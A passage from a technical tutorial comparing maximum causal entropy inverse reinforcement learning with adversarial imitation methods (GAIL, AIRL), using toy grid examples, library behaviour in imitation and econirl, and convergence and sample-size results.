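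The six-cell example from earlier takes more than one line to solve, but the method is the same. For the ten walks, with feature expectations of (0.1, 2.1), the loss is lowest at weights of about −13.7 for mud and 4.7 for the goal. As expected, these are far larger in magnitude than the true weights of −3 and 1. Their ratio, −2.9, is close to the true ratio of −3, though with only ten walks this is partly luck.

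The fitted policy takes the plain detour in 83.5% of walks and enters the mud in 10%. In another 3.1% it spends just one step at the goal, and in the remaining 3.4% it never reaches the goal, which happened in none of the demonstrations.

### The same gradient from maximum likelihood

There is another way to arrive at this loop, which makes no mention of matching features. Assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for some unknown weights, and choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The log probability of an action is $Q_t - V_t$. Summing over a demonstration (with the usual discount), averaging over demonstrations and cancelling the values as before gives

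$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\big)\Big] = w \cdot \mu_E - V_0(s_0) = -L(w).$$

Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising the dual loss. The cancellation assumes that the transitions in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics predict. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the two methods agree given unlimited data, and on any finite dataset if the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer point out that with a discount, the left-hand side is no longer the log of a proper probability, because it gives later actions less weight.

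In the A-and-B example, this turns the problem into a logistic regression with only an intercept, so ordinary statistics such as standard errors apply. With $n$ demonstrations, the standard error of $\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt{0.1875\,n}$. Twenty demonstrations, fifteen of them with an immediate switch, would give a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.1, so the loop can converge to many decimal places even when the estimate is very uncertain.

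The likelihood reading also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of features. For any reward $r_w(s,a)$ that is differentiable in $w$, such as the output of a neural network, the gradient keeps its form, with the features replaced by the derivatives of the reward:

$$\nabla L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w r_w(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w r_w(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

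Gleave and Toyer note that such a reward loses the original feature-matching justification but seems to work well in practice. In the A-and-B example, fitting can fail if the reward in A is $\theta^3$ instead of $\theta$. The gradient becomes $3\theta^2$ times the gap in switching probability, so at $\theta = 0$ it is zero and the loop stops at once, with a policy that switches 50% of the time. A zero gradient now means only that the reward's derivatives, which depend on the current weights, match on average between the expert and the policy. The fitting problem is also no longer convex, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to earn the expert's true return.

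*Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library imitation, shows why people accept this. It uses Cliffworld, a windy 4-by-7 grid with a horizon of 40 steps, and gives the learner only the coordinates of each cell. The expert is the soft-optimal policy for the true reward and has an average return of 325. A reward linear in the coordinates produced a policy with a return of 116. After 750 updates, that policy's expected number of visits to one cell still differed from the expert's by 12.9, although the gap was shrinking. A reward network with one hidden layer of 256 units reduced the largest gap for any cell to 0.05 and raised the return to 325.

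The linear reward did badly because coordinates are poor features for this task. A linear model with a separate weight for each of the 28 cells could represent any reward on cells exactly. The advantage of a network in a small environment is that it tends to give similar cells similar rewards, which helps when some cells appear rarely in the demonstrations.

### What the reward can depend on

In the six-cell example, a reward on features has two weights, a reward on states has six, and a reward on state-action pairs has thirty. Ten walks contain only sixty recorded actions, and most of the thirty pairs never occur in them. A reward on features needs the least data, but if the expert cares about something the features leave out, the fit will attribute its effects to the features that are included.

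A reward on state-action pairs is necessary when actions are penalized directly. The neural version of MCE-IRL in econirl, a Python library for estimating rewards from panel data, uses one by default, and its documentation gives the example of a grid where moving is penalized and staying is not. The tabular code in imitation accepts only rewards on states, though a comment in the source leaves open whether to support more. The choice between state and state-action rewards also affects whether the reward can be reused in another environment.

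When the user supplied no features, the main econirl estimator used to use the state's index number as the only feature. It now raises an error in that case if there is more than one action. It also warns when some combination of the user's action-dependent features adds the same amount to every action in a state, because comparisons between actions then can't determine all the weights. According to econirl's *Quick Start*, the reward is "only as interpretable as" the features, transitions and normalisation that the user provides.

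### Finite horizon or discount

With a finite horizon, one backward pass computes the policy exactly, and the policy can change as time runs out. This suits tasks with a deadline that the expert knows about. If the recording merely stopped after six steps, the model is wrong, because it describes an expert who knew when the task would end and had no reason to care about the last action.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, there is no final time step and one policy applies at all times, but the backward pass must iterate to a fixed point. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. At econirl's default of 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of a million can take about 1,400 sweeps for every update of the weights. The library recommends keeping $\gamma$ below 0.999 for numerical stability.

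Heim's version has no discount or fixed horizon and runs until the expert reaches a terminal state. The entropy bonus can therefore make it infinitely valuable to put off reaching that state. In cell D, for example, three of the five actions leave the expert in place. If each step there has reward $r$, waiting once more adds $r + \log 3$ to the soft value, so the value grows without limit unless $r$ is below $-\log 3$, or about −1.1.

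The horizon also affects how easily the model overfits. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show that the horizon controls the complexity of the policies the candidate rewards can produce. With few demonstrations, a planning horizon shorter than the expert's can therefore give a better policy. They suggest choosing the horizon by cross-validation, fitting on some demonstrations and testing on others.

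imitation supports only finite horizons, with no discount by default. It does accept a discount, but the code then has an inconsistency. During training, it applies the discount when it adds up state visits but not when it computes the policy, and after training it computes the final policy with the discount. The policy it returns is therefore not the one it fitted. The current development version of imitation has the same problem, so it is safer to leave the discount at 1.

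### Step size and stopping

In the A-and-B example, a step size of 1 is smaller than necessary, and $\theta$ takes 22 updates to get within 0.01 of the answer. With a step size of 4, the first three updates bring $\theta$ to 1, 1.076 and 1.093. With a step size of 16, $\theta$ overshoots to 4, falls to 0.29, rises to 3.14 and never settles.

The safe range of step sizes depends on the curvature of the loss, which for a single weight is at most the variance of the feature's total along a trajectory. In this example the total is 0 or 1, so the variance can't exceed 1/4, and gradient descent converges with any fixed step size below 8. A feature that can be 1 at every one of $T$ steps has a variance of up to $T^2/4$, which lowers the limit to $8/T^2$, or 0.005 for a horizon of 40. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses a similar argument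 for crowds of interacting agents. It proves that the finite-horizon dual is convex and has bounded curvature, so plain gradient descent with a fixed step size finds the optimum.

Such limits are usually pessimistic, so people use other schedules. Heim's guide divides a learning rate by a counter that starts at around 1,000 and rises by one with each update, which halves the step size after a thousand updates. The imitation library uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01. According to imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)*, training stops when the largest gap in expected state visits falls below 0.001, when the norm of the gradient falls below 0.0001, or after 1,000 updates.

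These defaults suit a neural network better than a handful of weights. Adam with this learning rate typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.01 per update, so reaching −13.7 for the mud would take well over a thousand updates, and the loop would stop before then. None of the tutorial's three Cliffworld runs had met either threshold by update 750, the last one logged. It helps to check which condition ended the run. When the loss is convex and there are few weights, a method that uses curvature, such as L-BFGS, is usually better and needs no learning rate.

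### Regularisation

The expert's feature expectations are estimated from a sample, so there is little reason to match them exactly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that regularising the weights can account for this uncertainty. If the policy only has to come within $\epsilon_j$ of the expert on feature $j$, the dual loss gains a penalty of $\sum_j \epsilon_j |w_j|$.

With 75 demonstrations of the A-and-B task, the standard error of the 75% switching rate is 0.05. With that as the tolerance, the loop stops at a switching probability of 0.70 and a weight of $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ instead of 1.10. The penalty pulls weights towards zero, and sets a weight to exactly zero if the uniform policy already matches that feature within the tolerance and no other feature matters. It also keeps the weights finite when the demonstrations would otherwise make them grow forever, but it makes the modelled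 expert more random than the real one.

A penalty on the weights' absolute values corresponds to a Laplacian prior, which assumes that most weights are close to zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 finding that the same prior is implicit in Ng and Russell's margin method. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a normal prior and rarely produces exact zeros. The imitation library adds no penalty by default. In the Cliffworld tutorial, the network trained on ten sampled walks already matched the expert's return, but the norm of its weights was still growing, from 20 at update 250 to 51 at update 750.

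### Known or estimated dynamics

Both passes need the transition probabilities. The imitation library takes them from the environment as a table. econirl also accepts a table, and has a helper function that estimates one by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.

Estimating the dynamics by counting transitions works for actions the expert tried often. If a state and action never occur together, the helper function assumes that the action leaves the expert in place. The expert never steps down from B into the mud in the ten walks, so the estimated dynamics would make that step impossible. The nine safe passages through B would then not be evidence that the expert avoids mud. In a grid with known rules, it is better to write the transition table by hand and use the demonstrations only to check it.

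If a problem has exactly two actions and the user supplies no transitions, econirl uses those of John Rust's bus problem, in which one action keeps an ageing engine and the other replaces it, resetting the mileage. This default would be wrong for A and B because it would treat "switch" as replacing the engine. With three or more actions, the library does not fill in missing transitions.

econirl's *MCE-IRL* describes a test on simulated data with 25 states, three actions and eight features, in which 3,000 simulated people made 100 decisions each. The estimator passed all ten checks, including the error in the reward (after adjusting for its level and scale) and the loss from planning with it under altered conditions. This is good evidence that the code works when the model is right and data are plentiful. It gives no information about estimated dynamics, because the test supplied the true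 ones.

### Where episodes end

Many environments end an episode early, on success or failure, which reveals information about the reward. Suppose that walks in the six cells ended on arrival at F. A learner that had found only that every step has a negative reward would head straight there, without having learned anything about the goal. According to the imitation library's documentation, learning the sign of the reward is enough to solve the task in two popular test environments, MountainCar and CartPole. It cites a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations, because its built-in reward happened to have the right sign. A comparison between methods in such an environment may therefore measure little more than which sign each method's reward tends to have.

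The documentation recommends fixed horizons instead. Converting a task means adding a "finished" state that no action can leave, and repeating that state at the end of every demonstration until it reaches the full length. This state usually has a reward of zero, as in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026).

In MCE-IRL, a state with zero reward can still have nonzero value. If all five actions are still available in the finished state, the entropy bonus is $\log 5$ per step, so finishing with four steps left has a value of 6.4. If only one action is available, finishing has no value, and the fitted reward for finishing must be higher to explain the same behaviour. The 2026 paper measures randomness relative to a reference policy. If that policy is uniform, random choices get no bonus anywhere, and the finished state has zero value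 however many actions it has. The weights can only be interpreted together with the version used to fit them.

An episode can also stop for reasons outside the task, such as the recording running out. *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for the Gymnasium environment library, distinguishes this truncation from termination. A truncated demonstration should not get a finished state, because the expert had not finished.

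Even with a fixed horizon, one has to decide how to treat the state reached by the last action. The `imitation` library counts visits to this state for both the expert and the policy, but gives it no reward in planning. If the expert behaves exactly like the model, the extra visits cancel on average. But suppose the expert in the A-and-B example always stays put at the second decision. The demonstrations then average $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$ visits to A. The model's second action is a coin toss for any $\theta$, so the policy's expected visits to A are its switching probability plus 0.5, which is less than 1.5 for every finite $\theta$. Fitting therefore increases $\theta$ without limit. Counting only the states in which the expert makes a decision gives $\ln 3$ again.

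## What adversarial methods do instead, and why the game is not needed

It would be natural to suppose that adversarial imitation solves a game between a reward and a policy, while MCE-IRL solves an ordinary minimisation problem. In fact both start from the same game:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

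where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrations. For a given reward, the inner maximum is the most by which any policy can beat the expert, counting the entropy bonus. The outer minimum looks for the reward that makes this lead as small as possible. With a linear reward, the expression is the Lagrangian $\Lambda(\pi, w)$ again. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took it as the starting point for GAIL, writing costs where this formula has rewards, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe it as the basis of both methods.

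MCE-IRL solves this problem by finding the best policy exactly for each reward, then adjusting the reward slightly. Adversarial methods instead alternate between small updates to the policy and small updates to the reward.

### With the policy solved exactly

Soft value iteration finds the best policy for a given $w$, so the inner maximum becomes a function of $w$ alone. This function is the convex dual loss that the fitting loop minimises. Its gradient is the gap in feature expectations, and minimising the loss involves no opponent.

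The curvature also has a simple form. Define the feature advantage $A^\phi_t(s,a)$ of an action as the feature totals that the policy can expect after taking it, minus the average over the actions the policy might take in that state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, without discounting,

$$\nabla^2 L(w) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[A^\phi_t(s_t,a_t)\, A^\phi_t(s_t,a_t)^\top\big].$$

In the example with states A and B, the policy switches at the first decision with probability $p$. Switching leads to one step in A and staying leads to none, so the average is $p$ and the two feature advantages are $1-p$ and $-p$. Their mean square is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. The second decision adds nothing, since neither action changes the count. At the fitted value of $p = 0.75$ the curvature is 0.1875, which also appeared in the standard error of $\theta$. A sum of squares is never negative,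 so the loss is convex. The curvature is zero only for changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour.

Convexity depends on the outer loss as well as on having an exact policy. With random dynamics and finite data, the dual loss differs from the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, and only the dual loss is always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one recorded trajectory and an action that leads to either state with equal probability. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function. The loop in the previous section keeps the convexity guarantee because it compares feature expectations. Differentiating the likelihood of the recorded actions on an icy grid instead would lose that guarantee.

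### Guided cost learning

All this requires a transition table. A walking robot has continuous states and no such table, and most industrial plants don't have one either. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses AIRL because maximum entropy IRL needs explicit dynamics and a normalising constant that is intractable in large spaces. Adversarial methods only need to run a policy and record what happens.

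Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, was a step in this direction. Without a table, the hard part of the gradient is $\mu(\pi_w)$, which requires trajectories from the soft-optimal policy. As Gleave and Toyer explain, guided cost learning samples trajectories $\tau_i$ from some other policy $q$ and corrects for the difference by weighting them:

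$$\mu(\pi_w) \approx \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\, \phi(\tau_i)}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\tau_i))}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the feature total of a trajectory and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that $q$ assigns to its actions. This is importance sampling. The numerator comes from the 2008 path formula, so the method is sound only for deterministic dynamics.

The six cells show why the choice of $q$ matters. Suppose $q$ picks all six actions uniformly at random. Of the 15,625 possible action sequences, 15 follow the plain detour, or about one in a thousand. With the fitted weights of −13.7 and 4.7, the detour should make up 83.5% of the weighted average. A batch of 1,000 samples will contain about one detour on average, and 38% of batches will contain none. The estimate from a batch with no detours describes a policy that never takes the detour, so the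 reward update will be badly wrong.

Guided cost learning therefore keeps improving $q$. After each change to the reward, it trains $q$ for a few steps of reinforcement learning to maximise the reward plus entropy. It doesn't need to train $q$ to convergence, because the weights correct for the remaining difference. In practice, the original method also needed to mix the samples with an approximation of the expert's distribution, and to use regularisers and a network design suited to reaching a goal.

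### GAIL

Ho and Ermon objected that IRL repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem to get a reward, yet many researchers then judge the result by the policy it produces. They proposed looking for the policy directly.

Their theorem is about the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits each state-action pair. Suppose someone runs IRL with a convex penalty $\psi$ on the cost function, and then plans with the result. They will end up with the policy that minimises

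$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi),$$

where $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the expert's. If there is no penalty, the two must match exactly. Ho and Ermon point out that this is a bad idea with a finite sample, since the policy could then never visit a pair that happens to be missing from the demonstrations. It is a problem for MCE-IRL too, if one gives every state-action pair its own weight and no regularisation.

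GAIL uses a particular penalty for which the distance becomes a classification problem. In the form that *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives, with a weight $\lambda$ on the entropy, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_E[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The best discriminator is $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$. Substituting it into the formula turns the first two terms into the Jensen-Shannon divergence (up to constants), a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The outer optimization is now over the policy and the inner one over the reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that the order of the two optimizations can be exchanged when the cost function is unrestricted, so this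 changes the algorithm but not the solution.

In each round, GAIL runs the current policy and uses the new data and the demonstrations to improve the discriminator slightly, without computing the best one. It then improves the policy slightly with a reward based on the discriminator's output. Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one step, to prevent noise in the gradient from making training diverge.

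If GAIL succeeds completely, the policy's data look just like the expert's, and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. That constant output is as useless a reward as zero, so GAIL can provide a policy, but recovering a reward requires another method.

### AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by building the reward into the discriminator. An earlier proposal had done so for whole trajectories, but when they implemented it, the estimates varied too much and it learned very poorly. AIRL classifies single state-action pairs instead:

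$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The only thing to learn in the discriminator is $f$, usually a neural network, because the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes from the current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
2. Update $f$ by logistic regression, so that $D$ better separates the expert's pairs from the policy's.
3. Set the policy's reward to $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
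4. Update the policy with any reinforcement learning method.

The reward in step 3 simplifies. Since $D/(1-D) = \exp f / \pi$, it equals

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Summed along a trajectory, this is the return for the reward $f$ plus the usual entropy bonus. Training the policy in AIRL is therefore the soft planning problem of MCE-IRL, which can be solved by soft value iteration when the transition table is known. Fu and colleagues did this in a small test with 16 states and four actions. They used trust region updates only for the continuous control tasks.

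Whether AIRL is adversarial is debatable. In an adversarial game, the discriminator stays fixed while the policy improves, so the $\log \pi$ in the reward would refer to the old policy. In AIRL, this term changes along with the policy. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) observes that the resulting update matches no known adversarial objective, and derives AIRL from a formulation without a game.

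If training succeeds and the policy equals the expert's, the best discriminator is again 1/2 everywhere, which now means $\exp f = \pi_E$, so $f = \log \pi_E$. If the expert is soft-optimal, $\log \pi_E$ is the soft advantage, $Q - V$. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, $f$ still contains information about the expert at this point.

In the A-and-B example (counting the time step as part of the state, since AIRL's policies don't depend on time), $f$ would be $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$ for switching at the first decision and $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$ for staying. The difference is $\ln 3$, which is also the reward MCE-IRL recovered for each decision in A. But that reward is the same whichever action the expert took, while $f$ is higher for switching. Planning with either one gives the same policy here. Fu and colleagues add a shaping term to $f$ because they want rewards that also work under other dynamics.

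### When AIRL follows the same gradient

AIRL and maximum entropy IRL can share a solution without taking the same route to it. To compare the routes, differentiate the discriminator's objective with respect to the parameters of $f$, keeping the policy fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t (1 - D)\,\nabla f(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D\,\nabla f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If $D$ is 1/2 at every pair, this is half the difference between the expert's and the policy's totals of $\nabla f$. Gleave and Toyer prove that this is half the maximum entropy IRL gradient if there is no discount, the dynamics are deterministic, and $f$ and $\pi$ are already the soft advantage and soft-optimal policy of the same reward. Under these conditions, the values cancel along a trajectory as before, so the total of $f$ is the return minus the value of the start, and that value is the same for the expert and the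 policy.

People routinely use AIRL with a discount, so the first condition usually fails. The third is more fundamental, because nothing in the training keeps $f$ a soft advantage. This is easy to check, since the exponentials of a soft advantage over the actions in a state are the policy's probabilities and must add up to one. A network that starts at zero everywhere gives a sum of five in each of the six cells. Gleave and Toyer say that their result helps explain why AIRL often works well, but doesn't show that it converges.

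### What goes wrong when both sides move

Even without neural networks, sampling noise or a discriminator, updating the policy and reward in turn can cause trouble. Take the A-and-B example again, with the same step size of 1 for $\theta$. With exact planning, the log-odds of switching always equal $\theta$. Suppose instead that at each update they move only a tenth of the way towards $\theta$:

| Updates | $\theta$ | Actual policy switches | Soft-optimal policy for $\theta$ switches |
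|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 | 55% | 76% |
| 14 | 1.86 | 75% | 87% |
| 24 | 1.39 | 81% | 80% |
| 39 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |
| Limit | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |

After five updates, $\theta$ is nearly right, but the policy hasn't caught up, so the loop keeps increasing the reward for A. By the time the policy switches as often as the expert, $\theta$ is 69% too high. The policy then overshoots, and $\theta$ falls too far.

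In the second and fourth rows, the policy's behaviour seems to match the expert's perfectly, yet the reward is furthest from the correct one, because $\theta$ changes direction when the behaviours match. Someone who stopped after 14 updates would have a good policy and a bad reward, and would discover this only when they planned again using that reward. This can't happen in MCE-IRL, because the policy is always computed from the current reward.

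The swings die down here because of the entropy bonus. Without it, the best response to any positive $\theta$ would be to switch every time, and $\theta$ and the policy could circle indefinitely. Updating the reward more slowly also helps. A step size of 0.1 prevents overshoot, but $\theta$ then takes about 200 updates to come within 0.01 of the answer, compared with 22 under exact planning and a step size of 1. The right speed for the reward updates depends on how fast the policy adapts, which nobody knows in advance in a large problem.

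Updating a discriminator can change the score of behaviour that has stayed the same. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates GAIL with an example in which a discriminator update lowers the score of the learner's trajectories from 0.7 to 0.5, just after the policy had been improving under the old scores.

A discriminator can also learn too slowly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, warns that one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained. The reward is then noisy, and the policy can exploit its errors. The paper's remedy is to update the discriminator several times per policy update, keep a store of old examples to train on, and cap the size of the reward.

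Training the discriminator harder risks the opposite problem. Early on, the policy behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) identifies the discriminator's rapid overconfidence at this stage as a key challenge. In AIRL, both terms of the gradient formula above nearly vanish when $D$ is close to 1 on the expert's data and close to 0 on the policy's, so the reward gets the least correction when the two behaviours differ most. In MCE-IRL, the gradient is the difference in feature expectations, which is large in the same situation.

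An overconfident discriminator can also hurt the policy. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), it may give poor transitions scores near one, causing huge spikes in the reward and unstable updates. With the common reward $-\log(1-D)$, a score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.7, while a score of 0.9999 gives 9.2.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from legged robots. *PDM* (2026) traces the discriminator's early saturation to a few features that readily separate the reference motions from the robot's own. Making the reference trajectories physically feasible improved the robot's performance but only slightly narrowed the gap in the discriminator's outputs. Training the discriminator on noisy runs of two policies in the same simulator did reduce saturation. One policy tracks the reference motions, and the other performs the task. All the input features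 then contributed to the discriminator's output. But more noise also made the tracking less accurate, so this remedy can make the reward less informative about the expert's motion.

The results also depend on how the discriminator's output is turned into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the usual choices. AIRL's reward encourages state-action pairs that the expert visits more than the policy does, and equally penalises pairs that the expert visits less. GAIL's reward only encourages the pairs that the expert visits more. The paper argues that researchers derived these functions from divergence theory and neglected whether training with them is stable.

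The cases above are good evidence that instability is a problem in the settings where people use adversarial methods, but weaker evidence about small environments. They involve neural networks and large or continuous spaces, and several come from papers that propose a fix, which is a reason to stress the problem. None compares adversarial training with MCE-IRL on a small grid. The toy example shows that lag alone can cause oscillation, but also that patient tuning can remove it.

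### The game itself can be well behaved

If the shared objective were the source of the instability, MCE-IRL would suffer from it too. There is also a more direct argument. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error of playing the game for $K$ rounds in terms of regret, the total by which a sequence of choices falls short of the best single choice in hindsight. If $\bar r$ is the average of the rewards over all rounds, then

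$$L(\bar r) - \min_r L(r) \le \frac{\text{regret of the rewards} + \text{regret of the policies}}{K}.$$

Exact planning makes the second term at most zero, since no fixed policy can beat the best policy for each round's reward. Projected gradient descent keeps the first term to the order of $\sqrt{K}$, so the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Methods that improve the policy in small steps can match this rate if they are designed to keep policy regret low. Some have policy regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, at least in tabular and linear environments.

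Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, went further in September 2026. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized adversarial imitation learning, adds a penalty to each side of the game. The policy pays for straying from a reference policy, which amounts to the usual entropy bonus if the reference is uniform. The reward pays for its squared size, averaged over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits. With $K$ episodes of interaction and $N$ demonstrations, they prove that the gap from the solution of this regularised game is of order

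$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the gap takes about twice as many episodes and demonstrations. Earlier general guarantees, for the ordinary imitation gap, required about four times as many of each. The two penalties give both sides of the game curvature. On the reward side, this controls the errors that come from reusing a finite set of demonstrations and from the randomness of the learner's own trajectories. On the policy side, it makes the loss from imperfect planning depend on the square of the errors in the estimated values, so small errors matter much less.

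The theorem holds for a convex class of bounded rewards and for value functions of limited complexity, with penalties that stay fixed as the data grow. It concerns the average over all episodes, not the last policy or reward. So it doesn't cover GAIL or AIRL as people usually run them, with neural networks and a few gradient steps on each side, and it doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is the expert's own. It does show that learning with an adversarial objective can be fast and reliable, even when the dynamics are unknown and the expert's policy is stochastic. The instability in practice must then come from how people solve the game. Gleave and Toyer suggested in 2022 that a method derived directly from MCE-IRL, without a transition table, would probably be more stable than the existing approximations.

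In each episode, the algorithm runs soft value iteration, using estimates from all the transitions so far instead of a transition table and adding a bonus for actions it has little data on. It then follows the resulting policy once and takes a single step on the reward. In the six cells the table is available, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate or explore, and apart from the penalty on the reward, it is essentially the MCE-IRL loop.

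## How far the stability goes, and the signs that it has ended

The claim that MCE-IRL is stable may mean that the optimiser converges, that repeated runs give the same answer, or that slightly different demonstrations would give a similar reward. Proofs of all three exist for small environments with known dynamics, but they require different conditions, so a fit can converge and still depend heavily on one or two demonstrations.

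### Convergence of the optimiser

Planning with a finite horizon is exact. With an infinite horizon, it converges if the discount is below 1, because each sweep of soft value iteration is a contraction. If two guesses at the values differ by at most $c$ in any state, their $Q$ values after one sweep differ by at most $\gamma c$, since the rewards are the same and the discount multiplies everything else. Taking the log-sum-exp can't widen this gap, because raising every $Q$ by $\gamma c$ raises the result by exactly $\gamma c$, and raising only some of them raises it by less. Repeated sweeps therefore bring all starting guesses to the same values. The argument requires discounting the entropy bonus along with the reward, as Gleave and Toyer do.

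The sweeps are easy to stop too early. If the last sweep changed the values by at most 0.001, they can still be wrong by up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount, or almost 0.1 at a discount of 0.99. The gradient is then slightly wrong at every update, and the weights may converge to the wrong point.

With exact planning, the loss is convex with bounded curvature, so gradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$ reduces it to its lowest possible value. Near the minimum, each update multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. In the A-and-B example the curvature is 0.1875, so a step size of 1 leaves 81% of the error after each update and a step size of 4 leaves 25%.

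The loss can converge while the weights grow without bound, which happens when no finite weights minimize the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prevent this by keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero. Some weights in that range then always minimize the loss, but they may lie on its boundary, in which case their size reflects the bound and not the expert.

### Agreement between runs

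Tabular MCE-IRL uses no random numbers, so running it twice on the same data gives the same answer. Different starting weights also lead to the same answer if the loss curves upwards in every direction, because the loss then has only one minimum. Checking the curvature at one setting of the weights is enough, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions with zero curvature are the same everywhere. If any such directions exist, runs from different starting points can end with different weights but the same policy.

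Adversarial training normally samples trajectories and starts from random networks, so its runs differ at least a little. In a comparison on unseen dynamics, Villin and colleagues ran tabular GAIL and tabular IRL 20 times each. GAIL's standard error was 2.3 times that of IRL with one type of training set and 4.7 times with another. But GAIL's average losses were also larger, and relative to those averages its standard errors were only 1.6 and 1.2 times as large as IRL's.

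These figures don't isolate the variation between runs, because each run drew new environments and the IRL method estimated the policy's feature expectations from simulated trajectories instead of computing them with a forward pass. A direct test would keep the environment and demonstrations fixed and change only the random seed. The argument that MCE-IRL is more repeatable is sound, but without such a test, the size of the practical benefit is unknown.

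### Sensitivity to the demonstrations

Suppose there are 20 demonstrations of the A-and-B task, and one of them changes from staying to switching:

| Demonstrations that switch | Fitted $\theta$ | Change in $\theta$ after one more switch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | +0.75 |
| 19 of 20 | 2.94 | infinite |

In every row, the policy's probability of switching rises by the same five percentage points. The weight moves further in the lower rows because behaviour hardly responds to $\theta$ once switching is almost certain. The curvature, $p(1-p)$, measures this response and falls from 0.1875 at 75% switching to 0.0475 at 95%. A small change in the expert's feature expectations moves the weight by roughly that change divided by the curvature. With several weights, the worst case depends on the minimum curvature, found in the direction where behaviour responds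 least.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a guarantee about sample size for rewards that are linear in the features. Let $\hat w$ be the weights fitted to $n$ demonstrations, $w_\star$ the weights that unlimited data would give, and $H = \nabla^2 L(w_\star)$ the curvature matrix. Classical statistics predicts that, for large $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w - w_\star)^\top H\, (\hat w - w_\star)\big] \approx \frac{d_\star}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat w) - L(w_\star)\big] \approx \frac{d_\star}{2n}.$$

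Here $L$ is the loss that unlimited data would give. They prove that bounds of this form also hold with high probability for finite $n$, once $n$ passes a threshold. The excess loss on the right equals the excess divergence, which is how much worse the fitted policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy in the model does. Four times as many demonstrations cut this divergence to a quarter and halve the typical error in the weights. Earlier guarantees showed the excess loss falling only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and those for the weights required the demonstrations to cover every state.

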